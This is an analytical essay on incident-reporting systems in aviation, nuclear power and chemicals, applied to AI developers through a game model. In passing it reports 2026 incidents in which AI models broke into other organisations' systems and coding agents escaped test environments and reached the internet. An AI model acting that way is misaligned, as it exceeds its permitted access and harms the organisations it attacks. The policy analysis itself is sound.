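On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

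The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976. The FAA asked NASA to run the system because it knew people would not readily confess to the agency that punishes them, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the agency handles a report:

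1. A pilot, controller, flight attendant, mechanic or anyone else describes an incident or a hazard, online or on paper.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it reveals a hazard, they can send a warning, without names, to whoever is able to fix it.
3. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up details.
4. NASA removes everything that could identify the reporter. It returns the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name and a date stamp, which serves as a receipt.
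5. NASA adds selected reports to a public database and destroys the originals.

The FAA does not ask NASA for the reports and cannot use them in enforcement. It may still learn of a violation in some other way, for example from a controller who saw it. Under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it can then record the violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if they meet four conditions:

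- The violation was not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

NASA does not anonymize reports of crimes or accidents. It sends crime reports to the Justice Department and accident reports to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), and informs the FAA of both.

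The waiver gives people a selfish reason to report. A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude can't know whether anyone noticed, and the receipt protects them if someone did. The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now generally receives more than 10,000. NASA counts over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026, a quieter month, airline and air taxi pilots sent in just over half of the 8,846 reports.

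Those numbers show that people trust the system, but they don't measure whether it prevents crashes. NASA has sent out more than 8,150 alerts but cannot order anyone to act on them, and it acknowledges that nobody can count accidents that did not happen. Some alerts have had small, concrete successes. After one, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted marking that pilots could miss in bad weather.

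ASRS reporters are individuals who worry about their licences and jobs, so the system solves a somewhat different problem from Alder's, which is the risk of losing business to Birch. A second aviation programme is closer to Alder's situation because airlines themselves supply the data.

### Airlines pool their flight data

Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) began in October 2007. Accounts of how many airlines founded it range from four to eleven, and ASIAS itself gives seven. According to McCollum's *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, 46 airlines were taking part by its fifteenth anniversary, and they ran more than 99% of American airline operations.

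The airlines contribute digital records from their aircraft and safety reports from their employees. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013) describes the safeguards for this information. Each airline removes its crews' names and its own name before sending the data. MITRE, a research organisation that works for the FAA, holds the data and combines them with radar tracks, weather records and other sources. A board of representatives from government, airlines, manufacturers and unions controls every use of the data.

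An airline can compare its own record with the average for similar airlines, but it cannot look up a named rival's record. The results of larger studies go to a joint team of government and industry, which decides what to change. An early study looked at cockpit warnings of high ground in northern California that pilots considered false or overcautious. Pilots could have learned to ignore real warnings as a result. The study led to three safety measures and helped analysts find the same problem elsewhere.

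In exchange for the airlines' trust, the regulator sees little of their data. In 2013 only about 70 FAA accounts could open the confidential data, and the inspectors who oversee airlines generally had no account. Among inspectors and analysts who knew of the system, 74% thought that national trends from it would improve their work. The FAA had promised to supply such trends by 2010, but inspectors still did not have them when the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2021) checked again.

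Collecting reports also achieves little if nobody looks for patterns in them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing 67 people. Several reporting systems had recorded thousands of close encounters between helicopters and commercial aircraft. The FAA mostly reviewed them one at a time to see whether anyone had broken a rule, according to an investigator quoted in Washington Examiner's *NTSB*. She added that FAA staff feared retaliation, and that managers often discouraged reports because they made a facility look bad. The NTSB's finding of probable cause included the FAA's failure to review the available data regularly. The army had taken only a limited part in safety reporting, and its safety staff did not recognise that helicopters routinely flew above their permitted height, according to NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to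 Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*.

### Nuclear operators watch each other

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission concluded that meeting the government's rules was not enough and told the industry to set and enforce its own higher standards. Nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year.

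INPO sends teams to evaluate every American nuclear plant. The evaluations of each plant were about 17 months apart at the time of GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). INPO also studies mishaps and tells other plants about those that could happen to them. Its reports are not public. It issues no regulations and has no legal authority over the utilities. Their executives sit on its board, which in 2007 consisted of 12 chief executives and two presidents of member companies, according to NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*.

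The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gets its influence from the other plant operators. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees described annual meetings at which chief executives learned how each other's plants had scored. An executive with a poor rating had to face the people best able to understand it. The ratings also affect what a plant pays Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own together. INPO identifies the plants that have flaws, but only to people who have a reason to want those flaws fixed.

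They wanted this because a second serious accident could have turned the public and Congress against every reactor in the country, however well its owner ran it. Federal law also makes reactor owners contribute if the damages from an accident at another company's plant exceed that plant's insurance. Most utilities had local monopolies at the time, so a bad rating for one did not bring customers to another.

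A shared fate does not solve the problem by itself, because each company still counts only its own share of the loss. In the worked model, Alder is 1 better off staying out than testing. Suppose that Alder and Birch would each lose 60 in an AI disaster, and that testing Alder's model lowers the chance of one by a percentage point. Each company then gains 0.6 from the test. Their combined gain of 1.2 is more than the 1 Alder gives up by testing, but Alder's own gain is less, so it still stays out. In the nuclear industry, peer pressure and insurance premiums helped to make up this kind of shortfall.

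Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) worked together with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and can fine their owners or shut them down. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that control-room operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a damning letter, and the company's top executives soon left. INPO's criticism carried more weight once the NRC had shown what could happen to an operator that ignored it.

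The NRC's inspectors at each plant had to read INPO's reports and check that the operator had told the NRC about any significant safety problem in them, but they could not keep the reports or base enforcement on them. GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, although in 1982 the NRC had cut back one type of special inspection because INPO did something similar.

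The public lost some information. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. This was a small share, since the NRC published about 90 notices a year. Operators also still had to report significant events to the NRC, and the NRC made those reports public. GAO nevertheless recommended that the NRC publish its notices even when INPO had already warned the industry.

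### Responsible Care and weak sanctions

In 1984, a leak from a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association then adopted the Responsible Care programme, in which members promised to follow codes on pollution, safety and openness to their neighbours. Like INPO, the programme aimed to protect a whole industry's reputation.

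Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, seems to have worked much less well. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, compared members with other American chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. It used the Toxics Release Inventory, a government record of each plant's chemical releases, and weighted the releases by toxicity. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly.

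King and Lenox attribute this to the lack of explicit sanctions. In those years a member could use the programme's name while doing little, without much risk of outside inspection or expulsion. A company with a poor record has a particular reason to join such a programme, because it gains most from sharing the other members' reputation.

The comparison is limited because companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways that the statistics missed. It also looks only at toxic releases, which were one part of what the programme covered. Non-members were under pressure to improve too, since the law made all large polluters publish their releases under their own names. This counts in favour of compulsory disclosure, because non-members did at least as well with disclosure alone as members did with both disclosure and the programme.

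### What AI developers share

The closest equivalent in AI is an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities in their models, threats to them and capabilities that could cause serious harm. The exchanges are private, so outsiders can't tell how much the companies share or whether they act on the information.

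The intrusions of 2026 suggest that the agreement has not yet done what aviation's systems do. All four developers whose models broke into other organisations' systems had signed it. OpenAI had early signs of trouble in May, but Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's public announcement in July. Either no warning was shared, or one was shared and did not prompt a search. In OpenAI's defence, its leaders had not understood the signs, so they could not have warned others about them.

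*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a system in which developers would tell governments about the models they are building and those models' risks and safeguards. Other developers and independent experts would receive the information on risks and safeguards, but not the commercially sensitive details of how a developer built its model. The system would cover near misses and test results, whereas the public AI Incident Database concentrates on harm that AI systems have already caused.

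Only developers that contributed reports would receive them from the others. This reciprocity rule addresses free riding, since Birch could no longer learn from Alder's tests while sharing nothing. It does less to address the risks of exposure. Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, recognise that developers may hesitate to accept these risks without assurance that competitors will too.

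For a voluntary system, they suggest that developers pay a bond in advance and get it back in stages as they take part in good faith. This could help in the worked model if Alder and Birch each pay a bond of 2 and the scheme starts only when both have paid. A developer that then doesn't test loses its bond, so it gets 0 instead of 2 if its rival tests, and −2 instead of 0 if its rival does not. Testing gives it 1 or −1 respectively, so it is better off testing in both cases. Each should also be willing to pay the bond, because the scheme gives each of them 1 instead of 0. But a third company, Cedar, can decline to join, and someone has to judge whether members are acting in good faith. If the members judge each other, they may be as lenient as the chemical companies were.

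Other proposals focus on outside researchers. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues called for standard reports on AI flaws and a centre that would send each report to every developer it might affect. This would be useful for jailbreaks, which often work on several companies' models. The year before, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues had asked developers to promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts for testing models in good faith. Kolt and colleagues instead want a safe harbour that protects developers that report flaws.

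| Arrangement | Status | Who receives the reports? |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontier Model Forum agreement** | Signed in 2025 | The other members |
| **California's incident reports** | Required by SB 53 since January 2026 | State officials, with a yearly public summary from 2027 that leaves out names |
| **Responsible reporting** | Proposed in 2024 | Governments, contributing developers and independent experts |
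| **Safe harbour for researchers** | Proposed in 2024 | The developer of the tested model |
| **Central flaw reporting** | Proposed in 2025 | Every developer that a flaw may affect |

### Why removing names protects AI developers so little

An anonymous incident at an American airline could have happened at any of 46 companies. If there are six leading AI developers, someone reading an anonymous report from one of them has a one in six chance of guessing which it was, even without using the details. Another developer can rule itself out, which raises its chance to one in five.

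The details then shorten the list of possible developers further. A report that a coding agent escaped from a particular outside firm's test points to that firm's few clients. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of tests alone can identify a developer. If a report on a released model includes a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards, anyone can try the prompt on all six companies' products and see where it works. The common body could leave the prompt out, but then the other developers couldn't use it to check their own models.

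Denials can undo anonymity too. Suppose that a developer loses 6 units when a flaw is published under its name. If customers know only that one of six developers has the flaw, they might suspect all six equally, so that each loses 1. Each of the five without the flaw can recover its loss by announcing that the flaw is not its own, and once all five have done so, everyone knows whose it is. This is the unraveling argument again, and it applies more strongly here than in most markets because there are so few sellers to rule out. Among 46 airlines, each would lose only about 0.13 and would have little reason to deny anything. A pool of AI developers would therefore need a rule that members neither confirm nor deny, and Cedar would not be bound by it.

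Anonymous reports could still be useful for statistics, such as how many times agents left their test environments in a year. Anonymity could also protect employees who report to a neutral body, as pilots do, although a developer might easily work out who on a small team had made the report.

### What could replace anonymity

Developers could publish under their own names but on the same day, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their test results in 2025. Because incidents happen at irregular times, a common body could collect them and publish a joint report every three months. A joint report on the intrusions of 2026 could have named all four developers at once, instead of leaving OpenAI exposed first, if the other three had looked for incidents and reported them. Joint reports would not help a developer whose record was much worse than the others'.

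If a danger is urgent, the body could warn all developers and any victims immediately instead of waiting three months, and publish the names later. Security researchers already do something similar when they give a software maker time, often 90 days, to fix a flaw before they describe it publicly.

Delay also reduces the commercial damage, because the developer may have repaired the flaw or replaced the model by the time customers hear of it. In the worked model, if delay cut the cost of a published flaw from 6 to below 4 and nothing else changed, testing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. But customers unknowingly use a flawed model during the delay, so it should last no longer than a repair needs. It should also have a fixed time limit, or a developer could keep a flaw secret by never finishing the repair.

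Limits on the use of reports in court could stop prosecutors from using a developer's own disclosures against it, as California has done with OpenAI's. A common date or a delay would not prevent this. The aviation rules suggest a compromise in which a court could refuse to accept a developer's report as evidence, but prosecutors and victims could still prove the same facts from logs, witnesses or the victim's own records. Developers would lose nothing by reporting an incident, but reporting it first would not shield them from that other evidence.

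A waiver of penalties needs more care when applied to AI developers. A pilot who reports a mistake has usually risked their own life and has little to gain from repeating it, whereas a developer might profit from careless testing and file reports to avoid penalties. The FAA's conditions would prevent some of this abuse, since they deny the waiver for deliberate violations, late reports and people with a recent violation on record.

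They also exclude accidents, which shows that a safe harbour for AI would be most useful for near misses. An attack on another company is closer to an accident, so the break-in at Hugging Face would probably not have qualified. The incident weeks earlier, in May, when an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet, might have. A developer has the least to lose by reporting a near miss, and its rivals still have time to check their own tests.
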